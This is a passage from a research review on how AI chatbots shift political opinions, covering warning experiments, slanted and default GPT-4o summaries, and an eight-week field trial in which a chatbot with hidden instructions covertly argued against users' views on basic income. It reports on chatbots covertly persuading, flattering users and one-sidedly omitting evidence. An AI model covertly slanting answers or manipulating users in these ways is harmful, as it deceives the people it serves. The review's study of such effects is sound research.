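Some of the results are hard to explain as politeness to the researchers. Participants had no reason to be more obliging to one version of GPT-4o than to another, yet the effects differed by about three points. Giving a campaign group a real email address is also a lot to do just to please a researcher. And to give the same answer a month later, someone who had only pretended to change their mind would have to remember the pretence or still feel bound by it.

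None of this shows how large the bias is. If people exaggerate how much their minds changed right after the conversation and later stop, part of the apparent fading is the exaggeration wearing off, and real changes of mind last better than the percentages suggest. The one-month result would then be the better estimate of the conversation's effect on beliefs. A stronger test would ask for the same opinion weeks later, among other questions, in a survey with no visible connection to the first.

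### Warnings

People also react to what they believe about the assistant. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic view that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT then tried to change their minds in three rounds of conversation. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning added true details about political donations and statements by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him beside a politician from that party.

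Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28% (95% interval 16% to 40%). The strongest warning also reduced the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34.4% to 22.1%. Participants who read it wrote more and argued more, so inattention does not explain the weaker persuasion. A milder warning, that AI systems may be biased in some unspecified way despite their developers' efforts, made no detectable difference.

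Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found a larger reduction from a warning that also didn't mention a party. They told participants that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may emphasise one side of an issue. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48.1%, and participants' general trust in AI did not fall significantly. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would take did not detectably increase the reduction.

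The estimate that warnings removed half of the persuasion is uncertain. Chatbots in these experiments usually argued against the participant's starting position, and every group had a persuasive chat. The average change of 8.4 points among unwarned participants therefore includes some ordinary drift towards the middle. If that drift is large, the warnings removed more than half of the real persuasion. But when Orchinik and Rand averaged the results in points instead of percentages, the warnings removed only about two points, so the proportion also depends on how the topics are averaged. The comparison between warned and unwarned participants is sound in either case.

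One general warning said the system might be imperfect, and the other said someone might be using it to manipulate the reader. Only one of them worked, perhaps because people discount arguments more when they suspect a motive than when they suspect an error. This is only a guess, because the trials also covered different topics. One corrected beliefs about economics, and the other mostly concerned matters of opinion.

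Politicians already issue such warnings outside the laboratory. Donald Trump has often called AI "woke", and Republicans in DiGiuseppe and Robison's unwarned group were more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against their party. An assistant with the same default framing for everyone may therefore have less influence on people who believe these attacks.

### A rough ceiling

The trials measure how much a persuasive conversation changes the views of people who have one, usually compared with people who did not discuss the subject. The effect on a population could be much smaller. If a tenth of a country's adults each had one conversation about the same issue, the assistants all argued for the same side, and each person moved by nine points, the national average would move by 0.9 points. If 40% of the effect remained a month later, the shift in the average would then be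 less than 0.4 points.

Campaign advertising can have a much larger effect in a survey than in an election. The advertisement in Chen and colleagues' survey raised support for a tuition policy by 13.5 percentage points, but Vargiu and Nai put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one point. Opinions on tuition rates are probably easier to change than votes, so dividing chatbot effects by 13 would not give a reliable estimate of their real-world size. But the settings also differ, because survey participants watch the whole advertisement and give their opinion immediately, whereas voters may ignore it, see the other side's, or forget both before election day.

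The laboratory figures are a rough upper limit on the effect of one conversation when the assistant's default framing isn't meant to persuade. A chatbot in a trial argues for one side and answers objections for several turns, while an ordinary assistant usually mentions both sides and stops when it has answered the question. If the user reads one answer and leaves, the six or seven points from a written argument in *Levers* are a closer limit than the nine or more from a conversation, although that text was also written to persuade.

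In *Levers*, conversations with more checkable factual claims tended to change opinions more, and differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in effects between conditions. Ordinary answers are also full of factual claims, so a default that mostly selects facts from one side could persuade in the same way without anyone intending it. Chen and colleagues' experiments cast some doubt on this mechanism, since instructions to rely on information gave no overall advantage and cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 points.

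Users who ask an ordinary question also have less reason to be on guard than participants who can see that a chatbot is arguing with them. If a short warning can reduce an effect by a quarter or a half, an effect might be larger when users suspect nothing. The ceiling applies to a single conversation, so the effect of repeated exposure could exceed it. Trials of uninstructed answers can test whether the lack of suspicion matters, but testing repeated exposure requires experiments that last for weeks.

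## Laboratory trials of ordinary and slanted answers

In some trials, the assistant has no instruction to persuade, and participants get the same kind of answer any user would get. In others, a hidden instruction makes the assistant favor one side, which tests how slant affects opinion but not how slanted real products are. The trials with unaltered assistants therefore come closest to testing default framing. Most of them found small shifts in opinion, but their results differ on whether an assistant shifts opinion more than another source would.

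### GPT-4o against Wikipedia

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, had 1,912 Americans read summaries of two historical events. The first was the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for five days. The second was the 1968 campaign by student groups called the Third World Liberation Front for courses on the history and culture of students of colour, which led universities to set up Ethnic Studies departments.

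Some participants read summaries taken from Wikipedia, and others read one of three versions written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. For the default version, the researchers told the model only to write as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they first told it to adopt a set of political opinions drawn from survey data. All the versions were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

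| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Difference in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

An effect of 0.14 SD is small. A randomly chosen reader of the default summaries would be more liberal than a randomly chosen reader of Wikipedia about 54% of the time. The move Shu and colleagues describe, from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one, is mostly an effect of rounding, because 3.47 is just below the halfway point between the two labels and 3.57 is just above it.

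The estimate is also imprecise. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had about 480 people, and the 95% margin of error on the 0.10 gap is about 0.09, so the true gap could be close to zero or nearly twice as large. The researchers found no significant effect of the default summaries among liberals, moderates or conservatives when they analysed each separately. Smaller groups give noisier estimates, so these analyses could have missed a real effect. But a Bayesian analysis, which compares the evidence for no effect with the evidence for some effect, moderately favoured no effect in each of the three, and this is harder to reconcile with the overall result.

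If the result holds up, it shows that an accurate summary can shift opinions even when nobody intended it to. But with only two events and one model, it can't show which way defaults push in general. Both events were left-wing protests, and a summary that dwells on protesters' grievances might create sympathy for the left in these cases but for the right in an account of a tax revolt. The researchers found some evidence against this explanation, since GPT-4o also tended to use liberal framings for many similar events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots. But they did not measure how those summaries affected readers.

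Karell says in Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) that the effects are modest but could compound for people who often use chatbots to look up facts. The experiment can't show whether they do, because each person read two summaries on one occasion.

### Conversations with no assigned side

In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in the UK whether feminism has gone too far, on a scale from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far). Most of them then discussed the question aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group only recorded their own views. When GPT-4o had no assigned position, opinions ended up 0.37 points closer to "not far enough" than in the control group. When the researchers told it to take the position that feminism has not gone far enough, without telling it to persuade anyone, the shift was 0.96 points. When they told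 it to take the opposite position, opinions moved the other way by 0.38 points.

GPT-4o therefore moved people about 40% as far when it had no assigned side as when it had one. In the trial with Wikipedia, the default summaries moved readers about half as far as the liberal ones. Both ratios have wide margins of error and come from one model, which OpenAI has since retired, on subjects where it leaned left. Still, they suggest that on such subjects, a trial with a deliberately slanted model might overstate the default's effect by a factor of about two.

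The transcripts may explain why GPT-4o was better at arguing one side. It engaged with the reasons of 83% of the users who disagreed when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, but only 24.5% when it argued the opposite, where it changed the subject more often. Frantzi and colleagues attribute this to the model's training, but they concede that there may be fewer good arguments for the second view. GPT-4o also flattered nearly everyone. Participants found conversations with more flattery more persuasive, but flattery had no detectable relation to how far their opinions moved, which is another reason to distrust people's own reports of being influenced.

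An assistant's political lean can differ from one issue to another. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive*, had 31 models answer survey questions as if they were American voters. Many gave far-left answers on one issue and far-right answers on another. Mistral Nemo, for example, gave strongly liberal answers on abortion and strongly conservative ones on gun control.

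The researchers then asked 1,500 people about four policies each. On randomly chosen questions, a chat box appeared, connected to a model that gave extreme answers on that topic. About two thirds of people's messages asked for information, and only 3.5% asked for the model's own position. When the chat box appeared, people were 5 percentage points more likely to give the same answer the model had given, although they had not seen it. The effect was 7 points on immigration and 8 on policing, and people who followed politics closely were no less affected.

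These figures are probably near the upper end of what defaults do, because Aldahoul and colleagues chose a model with extreme views for each topic. Participants also had to spend at least three minutes with the chatbot, whereas people without one typically answered in 16 seconds, so some of the 5 points may come from the extra time spent on the question.

### Search engines and citizens' deliberation

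Luettgau and colleagues gave their comparison group a search engine and about as much time as the chatbot group. Besides political views, they measured belief in true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Researching a topic made people more inclined to believe the true statements and less inclined to believe the false ones, with an estimated effect of 0.26 in the trial's statistical model. The estimated difference between chatbot and search engine was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The UK AI Security Institute, which employs the researchers, concludes in *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* that worries about chatbots' impact on politics and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated".

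That conclusion is fair for misinformation, but default framing does not depend on false statements. The summaries of the Seattle strike were all accurate, so a factual quiz might have shown no difference between their readers. The chatbots and the search engine may also have been less distinct than the design implies. Luettgau and colleagues note that most search engines now have AI features such as result summaries, so some people who searched may also have read an AI's wording.

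In a second trial, with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to be either persuasive or sycophantic, that is, to support whatever the user already believed. Neither version changed beliefs in true and false statements more than ordinary GPT-4o did, whereas in much larger trials, chatbots told to persuade moved opinions by nine points or more. These results may not conflict, because the persuasive chatbot in Luettgau's trial argued for a randomly chosen side and the reported estimate averages over both sides. Pushes in opposite directions would then largely cancel out, as they would with a sycophantic chatbot.

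A change of opinion can also be an improvement. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared the effect of chatbots with that of deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens answer the same survey before and after reading balanced briefings, discussing policies in small groups and questioning experts. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models, either about policies from four earlier polls or, in the control group, about travel. Among the 65 policy proposals, those that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations, and the control group showed no such pattern.

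If the polls show what people think once they are better informed, the average direction of the shifts is encouraging. But the chatbots left the gap between Democrats and Republicans about the same, whereas deliberation narrowed it by 0.31 points. Opinions also became slightly more spread out after the chatbot conversations, although the increase was not clearly different from the control group's. More than half of the proposals were about how chatbots should behave, and the researchers left out immigration because the facts had changed since the polls.

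The six models, which included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, had similar effects on opinion. But on average only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, too few to detect a difference as small as the one between GPT-4o and Wikipedia, so the result does not establish that it makes little difference which assistant people use.

Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* also looked at whether AI advice polarises people. The 1,500 participants made 30 kinds of decisions with advice from a model that flattered them and disproportionately offered reasons for what they were already inclined to do. On average, the advice still moved them away from their initial leanings, which most of the experts the researchers surveyed had not expected. A measurably sycophantic assistant therefore does not necessarily polarise its users, perhaps because even a friendly answer includes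 some considerations they had not thought of.

### Hidden slants

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, gave each of 299 Americans one of three versions of GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions made one version liberal and another conservative, while the third was neutral. Participants used it to learn about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. Their behaviour was quite ordinary, with about 81% starting by asking what the subject was.

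In a second task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services, and the model commented on their plans. Democrats who used the conservative version cut the share for education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal version raised the share for education by 5.0 points and cut the share for public safety by 6.6. People who noticed the model's bias were influenced as much as people who did not, though the researchers could not randomly assign who noticed it.

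On subjects that liberals usually favour, the neutral version of the chatbot moved both Democrats and Republicans to the left, and the liberal version moved them no further. Because the researchers used the neutral version as their baseline, the liberal slant appears to have no effect on these subjects. A comparison with people who used no chatbot might have shown that both versions moved opinions.

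*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) tested slant on another little-known subject, ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates instead of choosing one. Participants were randomly given AI search results that favoured or opposed the system, in a neutral or highly sycophantic tone. The slant strongly affected attitudes, and the sycophancy had a smaller effect. People who had already come across ranked-choice voting were less affected. Surprisingly, people who trusted AI more were also less affected by the slant. Testing unfamiliar subjects like these may be realistic, since Anthropic's usage data show that Claude's users were especially likely to want help deciding on ballot measures and judicial races.

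An assistant can also influence people when it helps them write. In an experiment described in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023), more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those who had an AI writing assistant biased for or against social media were twice as likely as those who wrote without AI to produce a paragraph that agreed with the assistant, and more likely to say they held that opinion.

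Mor Naaman and his colleagues later extended this work to political questions, such as whether people convicted of serious crimes should be allowed to vote. According to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*, more than 2,500 people took part, and the researchers secretly biased the AI's suggestions. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the bias. The team also warned participants about the bias, but to the researchers' surprise, the warnings did not reduce the shift.

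Warnings had worked in the trials by DiGiuseppe and Robison and by Orchinik and Rand, where a chatbot argued with participants. Someone warned about an argument knows what to be sceptical of. A suggested phrase becomes part of the writer's own essay, and people may be reluctant to doubt what they have just written. This is only a guess, because no trial here gave the same warning for both kinds of assistant. But a default framing, like a suggested phrase and unlike an open argument, has nothing to mark it as an attempt to persuade. It would be unwise to assume that a warning label on an assistant would protect its users.

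### Two results that are easy to misread

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents its experiment as a test of whether framing alone can persuade. In it, 336 Americans discussed defence spending with a chatbot that favoured cuts, favoured increases or was neutral. However, the hidden instructions for both slanted chatbots included the words "Persuasively convince the user", so the experiment tested instructed persuasion rather than framing alone.

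On an eight-point scale, preferred spending fell by 0.44 points with the chatbot that favoured cuts, fell by 0.25 with the neutral chatbot, and rose by 0.18 with the one that favoured increases. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance. Another 178 people dropped out or did not finish, and if some left because they disliked their chatbot's views, the remaining groups may not be comparable.

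Wise and colleagues also report a backfire effect, in which people moved away from the position the chatbot argued for. Of the 35 conservatives who talked to the chatbot that favoured cuts, 12 wanted more spending afterwards than before. But so did 9 of the 35 conservatives who talked to the neutral one, and a difference of three people could easily be due to chance. Among liberals, 11% of those who talked to the chatbot that favoured increases reduced their preferred spending, compared with 13% of those who talked to the neutral one. Wise and colleagues write that over half of the liberals who talked to the chatbot that favoured increases "resisted", but they seem to have counted everyone who did not change their answer. The experiment therefore gives little reason to doubt Coppock's finding that people on both sides usually move in the direction of the argument.

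A null result can also be misread. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues report that opinions "barely shifted" in an experiment with 266 Americans on 50 controversial topics. On a five-point scale, answers changed by an average of 0.87 points after a debate with the standard chatbot and by 0.75 points in the control group. But GPT-4o was instructed to take the side opposite the participant's, so this experiment did not test defaults either.

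Members of the control group read a statement opposing their own view, could search the web, and spent at least ten minutes reflecting. The small difference therefore suggests that a debate adds little to a written counterargument, not that opinions are fixed. Even this is uncertain, because the 95% interval on the difference runs from about −0.22 to 0.46 points. The measure also counts changes in either direction, so someone who became more convinced of their original view counts the same as someone who was won over.

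GPT-4o changed its position more than the participants changed theirs. By the end of the debates with the standard chatbot, it had moved by 1.2 points on average, usually towards the user's position. If an assistant shifts this easily when instructed to disagree, its default framing may also weaken over a long conversation.

### What the comparison group did instead

Much of the disagreement between these trials comes from differences in their comparison groups. The table shows what each comparison group did and what the measured effect therefore includes.

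| Trial | Comparison group | What the effect includes |
|---|---|---|
| Aldahoul and colleagues | Answered without a chatbot, typically in 16 seconds | Time to think, new information and the model's slant |
| Frantzi and colleagues | Recorded their own views | Conversation, new information and the model's slant |
| Hewitt and colleagues | Talked to a chatbot about travel | New information and the model's slant |
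| Luettgau and colleagues | Used a search engine | The difference between two ways of looking things up |
| Shu and colleagues | Read Wikipedia | The difference between two texts |
| Fisher and colleagues | Used a neutral version of the model | Only the slant that the researchers added |
| *AI-Supported Information Seeking* | Read results with the opposite slant | The whole distance between two slants |

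Aldahoul's 5 percentage points and Luettgau's near-zero difference could both be accurate for the same chatbots, because the measured effect depends on the comparison. Both trials used GPT-4o and Mistral models. Suppose that a few minutes' thought raises support for a policy by 1 point out of 100, reading any decent source adds another 4, and an assistant's slant adds 1 more. The assistant's effect is then 6 points compared with answering at once, 1 point compared with using a search engine that has no slant, and 2 points compared with using an assistant slanted equally the other way.

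Sample size explains some of the remaining disagreement. A trial that measures each person's opinion once needs about 800 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.14 SD. The comparison of GPT-4o with Wikipedia had roughly 480 per group, so its chance was a little under 60%. Trials of that size are more likely to reach statistical significance when chance has inflated their estimates, so a repeat might well find a smaller effect.

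Measuring opinions beforehand can make a trial much more precise. In Frantzi's control group, answers before and after correlated at 0.94, and with answers that stable, about 100 people per group could be enough. But people who have just given an answer may stick to it, or may guess what the researchers are looking for.

The closest evidence on how far apart two defaults would leave their users comes from Shu and colleagues' trial of liberal and conservative summaries. Readers of the two versions ended up 0.31 points apart, or about 0.4 SD, which is three times the gap between GPT-4o's default and Wikipedia. The same model wrote both versions, and both were accurate, but it wrote them in the character of a partisan. Two defaults that a company would seriously consider releasing are probably closer together.

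## Field experiments with an assistant used for weeks

Most of the trials described so far lasted one session and covered a subject the researchers had chosen. In ordinary life, people return to an assistant for months, mostly to talk about things other than politics, and nobody surveys them as soon as they finish. A field experiment keeps random assignment but lets people behave more as they normally would. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes one in which eight weeks of covert argument from a chatbot changed a political opinion about a tenth as much as one openly persuasive conversation did.

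### A chatbot with a hidden opinion

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about baseball or sinus treatments. This was clumsy, and people noticed. Velez and colleagues wanted to know what a company could achieve if it were more careful.

Researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and invited them to use a chatbot they had built. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5 and had web search, voice and most other features of a commercial product. People who already used another assistant could import a summary of their preferences. For four weeks before the experiment, the researchers paid participants to do weekly tasks with the chatbot, such as planning a trip, so that they would get used to it. Average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

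The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. The first group of 1,422 used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The chatbot was instructed to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally. Another 1,106 people used the chatbot without this instruction. The remaining 632 also used it without the instruction, but during the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

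Basic income was meant to be an easy case. American politicians seldom discuss it, so fewer people have a settled opinion, and it is relevant to everyday conversations about jobs and money. AI companies also have a plausible interest in it, since a non-profit chaired by OpenAI's Sam Altman has studied it as a response to unemployment caused by AI. To keep the persuasion subtle, a second model checked every mention of basic income, and participants never saw closing paragraphs that seemed forced.

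Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. Even so, the chatbot had few opportunities to raise basic income, and after five weeks only a third of the group with the hidden instruction had seen any mention of it. The researchers then gave all three groups a daily economic news story and a list of suggested topics about money and the economy. By the end, 60% of the group with the hidden instruction had seen at least one mention. The researchers estimated that reaching that many people without these additions would have taken another 11 weeks. Over the whole period, the chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of that group's conversations.

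### Eight weeks against one conversation

Everyone answered three questions about basic income in the final survey. The table compares the effects of the two kinds of persuasion, with 95% intervals in brackets where they matter most.

| Measure | Eight weeks of hidden argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in SDs | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
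| Change in a hypothetical vote on $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Typical number of words about basic income per persuasive conversation | 54 | 212 |
| Increase in the feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade, in SDs | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The smaller effect is barely distinguishable from zero. It counts as statistically significant because the researchers had registered a one-sided test, which looks only for movement in the intended direction. They also ran seven weekly surveys during the trial, asking just one of the three questions, and found no detectable effect and no sign of one building up. So it isn't certain that the hidden argument changed anyone's mind. There is much stronger evidence that the average effect was small, because even the top of the interval is less than a fifth of the effect of one open conversation.

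This result can't be due to unpersuasive models. Before the launch, the researchers tested both models in open conversations with 1,000 paid online participants. DeepSeek moved opinions on basic income by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude by 0.82.

Users of the chatbot with the hidden instruction rated it 0.12 SD more biased than users of the unmodified chatbot rated theirs, and they were 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues infer that a company that gave its chatbot such an instruction could lose customers. That seems likely, but the evidence is thin. The researchers treat these ratings as exploratory, and the differences are only just significant after correction for the number of questions asked. Both groups trusted the chatbot about equally and sent it about the same number of messages, although the weekly payment might have kept people using a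 chatbot they would otherwise have abandoned.

### How much of the gap is due to rarity

One obvious explanation for the small effect is that many participants never met the argument. The complier effect shows how far this explanation goes. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. (The figure is lower than 60% partly because some mentions took no clear side.) If the instruction could influence only these people, the effect on them was

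0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD,

with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.136. Had the chatbot reached everybody, and had the others responded in the same way, the effect would have roughly doubled. It would still have been only a fifth of 0.36. Rarity therefore accounts for a factor of about two in a tenfold gap, which leaves a factor of five to explain.

Fading over time probably explains some of the remaining difference. Among participants who had a conversation with an opening to bring up basic income within 24 hours of the final survey, the complier effect was 0.14 SD, compared with 0.087 SD for those who had one within a week. These figures are only suggestive, because people who discuss money the day before a survey may be unusual and the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data. If 0.14 is about right, though, fading accounts for another factor of two. The last factor of two and a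 half would then reflect the difference between a passing remark and an argument about four times as long, in a conversation about nothing else.

Velez and colleagues also tested whether people changed their minds more if their conversations gave the chatbot more openings to bring up basic income. They replayed each participant's conversations from before the experiment with the hidden instruction switched on, and counted how often the chatbot raised the topic. The third of participants with the most predicted openings later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the effect on their opinions was no larger.

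The researchers take this as a sign that the message did little even when people received it, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The average participant whose assistant had the hidden instruction had about 1.2 persuasive conversations. If each conversation had contributed equally to the overall effect, each would have added about 0.028 SD, and the top third would have moved only 0.03 SD further than the bottom third. A trial with 2,566 people in the final survey is too small to detect that difference, so the result is compatible with the remarks having either no effect or small effects that add up.

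### The same news in a laboratory and at home

Earlier media, like chatbots, had smaller effects outside the laboratory than in it. Psychologists were already trying to explain the discrepancy in the 1950s, as the title of *Reconciling conflicting results derived from experimental and survey studies of attitude change* (Hovland, 1959) indicates. Two later studies compared the two settings directly.

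In *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?* (2010), Barabas and Jerit used a government announcement about Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. In March 2007, they told randomly chosen survey respondents that Medicare's trust fund was due to run out in 2018, long before the one for Social Security pensions. Shortly afterwards, the share who knew which programme would run short first was 15 percentage points higher in this group than in the control group, and the share who believed Medicare was in crisis was 11 points higher.

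On 23 April the programme's trustees announced essentially the same facts, and newspapers and television programmes carried 54 stories about them. Among people who hadn't received the information in the survey, 47% knew the right answer before the announcement and 45% afterwards. Those whose main news source had carried the story seemed to gain 13 points more than the others, though this could be due to chance. Barabas and Jerit found no clear change in anyone's belief that Medicare was in crisis. But the group that had probably seen the news had only 53 people, and the researchers calculated that they had only slightly better than an even chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the survey.

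They attribute the difference mainly to exposure. Almost everyone who takes a survey sees the information in its questions, whereas the trustees' announcement competed with news of Boris Yeltsin's death and a scandal over dismissed federal prosecutors. Building on Hovland, they argue that a survey experiment may predict effects on the most attentive people in a population but not on the population as a whole.

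Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013), in *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects*, had a better design because they randomly assigned people to the setting as well as to the message. They drew 12,000 people from the voter rolls around Tallahassee, Florida, invited 6,000 to a university computer room and put the other 6,000 in a field experiment. Half of those who came to the computer room read four stories from the local newspaper that were unflattering to the state's governor, Rick Scott. In the field experiment, half of the households received the same newspaper free on Sundays. All participants answered the same questions in roughly the same weeks.

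| Outcome | Change in the laboratory (417 people) | Change in the field (1,135 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Approves of Governor Scott | −9 points | +1 point |
| Wants property and business taxes cut | −13 points | −3 points |
| Names the state budget as the most important issue | +10 points | 0 points |
| Approves of President Obama (not in the stories) | −1 point | +2 points |

Jerit and colleagues tested identical newspaper stories on people from the same city, either in a laboratory or in the field, where the newspaper arrived at their homes. Of 17 outcomes, six changed detectably only in the laboratory and one only in the field. The gap between the settings was largest on questions closely related to the stories, where participants could most easily guess what the study was about, and it tended to shrink when the time between reading and answering was similar in both settings. The average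 gap was only about three percentage points, and for most outcomes neither setting showed an effect. But a nine-point drop in the governor's approval appeared in the laboratory and not in the field. Because the stories were identical, the message itself can't be the reason for that difference.

### Why nobody can multiply a laboratory effect by the number of users

Suppose half of a country's adults use an assistant, and the country holds a referendum on paying everybody $1,500 a month. If the open conversation in Velez and colleagues' trial had the same effect on all users, the predicted swing would be 10.5 points. The effect of the eight weeks of hidden argument implies a swing of half a point, with a margin of error that includes zero. Both predictions are based on voters from the same sample answering the same question, so neither the issue nor the type of participant explains why the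 first is 21 times the second.

Laboratory researchers recruit the audience and choose the topic, but people using an assistant on their own decide what to talk about, and they seldom choose politics. On Velez and colleagues' platform, abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting someone's attention the difficult one. He cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, a campaign spends $48 to $75 to persuade one voter with a language model and $100 by traditional methods. A chatbot may be several times as persuasive as an advertisement, but on those figures it cuts the cost of persuading a voter by about a quarter to a half.

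Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that one campaign in the American midterm elections used chatbots to canvass voters by text message, and 1.7% of the targeted voters replied. He also points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated election advertising, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This second argument is much weaker because advertisements are not conversations, polls miss for many reasons, and a one-point effect would be undetectable within a four-point polling error.

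Timing also inflates laboratory results, since much of the effect fades within a month. Most persuasion trials present a single argument and immediately ask for an opinion, so they can't show how much of the effect remains after an opponent replies.

Experiments that randomise individuals miss the wider social effects that an assistant would have at scale. When 1,422 people use a chatbot that argues about basic income, no politician or newspaper responds. If an assistant with hundreds of millions of users did the same, its critics would publicise it, its rivals would advertise their neutrality, and some users would start to distrust it on everything. But users would also repeat what they had read to friends, and journalists might copy its wording into articles. The population-level effect could therefore be smaller or larger than the individual effect multiplied by the number of users, and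 adding participants to the experiment would not show which.

The risk of being noticed also limits what a company could do. Participants found the open conversation far more manipulative than the hidden remarks, but they couldn't switch to a competitor during the survey, as a company's users could. A company that wanted the larger effect would have to accept that users would notice, and laboratory trials of warnings suggest that people who notice are harder to persuade.

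Some of these limits do not apply to default framing. The chatbot in the basic income trial and the text-message campaign both had to introduce a subject that people had not asked about. Someone who asks an assistant about abortion law is already paying attention, and receives any slant in the answer along with the information they asked for.

### When the user raises the subject

A pilot study by Velez and colleagues comes closer to this situation, and its results point in the opposite direction. In July 2026, while participants spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot, the researchers paid them to discuss social media with it. For a random half of participants, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health and not to mention harms unless asked. For the other half, it had hidden instructions to give a balanced account.

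While the instructions were in force, people with the favourable chatbot were 0.168 SD more positive about social media than those with the balanced one. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101 SD, or 60% of the original. It then fell to between 0.06 and 0.08 SD for several more weeks, and after nine weeks it was 0.03 SD, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

Of the five survey questions, answers shifted most on whether heavy use harms young people and whether scientists agree that social media is harmful. People's overall judgement of whether social media does more good than harm shifted less than half as far. Eight weeks later, agreement that scientists consider it harmful was still about 0.1 SD lower. One might expect this pattern from a chatbot that leaves out unfavourable evidence, since it distorts people's picture of the facts more directly than their values. An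 evaluation that measured only overall opinions could miss the larger shifts in factual beliefs.

The pilot by Velez and colleagues is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that an AI company would have to persuade openly to have a meaningful effect. They class the pilot with the open conversation because they had told participants what to discuss, but the chatbot concealed its purpose, as it did when it slipped in remarks about basic income. The difference was that the pilot's slant was in the answer to the user's own question. Its effect was about five times as large as that of the remarks, and close to the 0.14 SD difference between readers of GPT-4o's historical summaries and readers of Wikipedia.

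The pilot has several limitations. The researchers had not registered it in advance, and between a third and a half of participants skipped any given survey, though the two groups skipped about equally. The chatbot never mentioned a drawback unprompted, which made it more one-sided than any default a company would be likely to defend in public. Because the researchers paid everyone in the pilot to raise the subject, 0.168 SD is an estimate of the effect on people who ask about it, not on the population.

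### How far the trial bears on defaults

The main trial by Velez and colleagues is the best evidence so far on the effect of an undisclosed political instruction in a chatbot that people use for weeks. Velez and colleagues give several reasons why a real attempt might achieve even less. Opinions on basic income should be easier to move than opinions on immigration, and the payments and suggested topics created more opportunities for persuasion than ordinary use would. They also say a determined company might achieve more. It could train a model to be persuasive instead of just instructing it, or steer it towards slanted sources, and its users would have known the assistant for longer than a month. Participants in the trial had also read in the consent form that they might encounter persuasive information, which may have made them more wary.

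These caveats concern a company that sets out to persuade. A default framing differs from the trial's treatment in other ways, including direction. The chatbot argued against each participant's own view, so it argued against basic income with 903 people and for it with 519. Complete success would have made supporters and opponents switch sides, while a modest effect would draw the two sides together and might hardly change the average. A default usually leans the same way for everybody, including users who already agree with it. The shift in the national average therefore depends on how many people disagree with the default, and it can't be inferred from the trial's 0.034.

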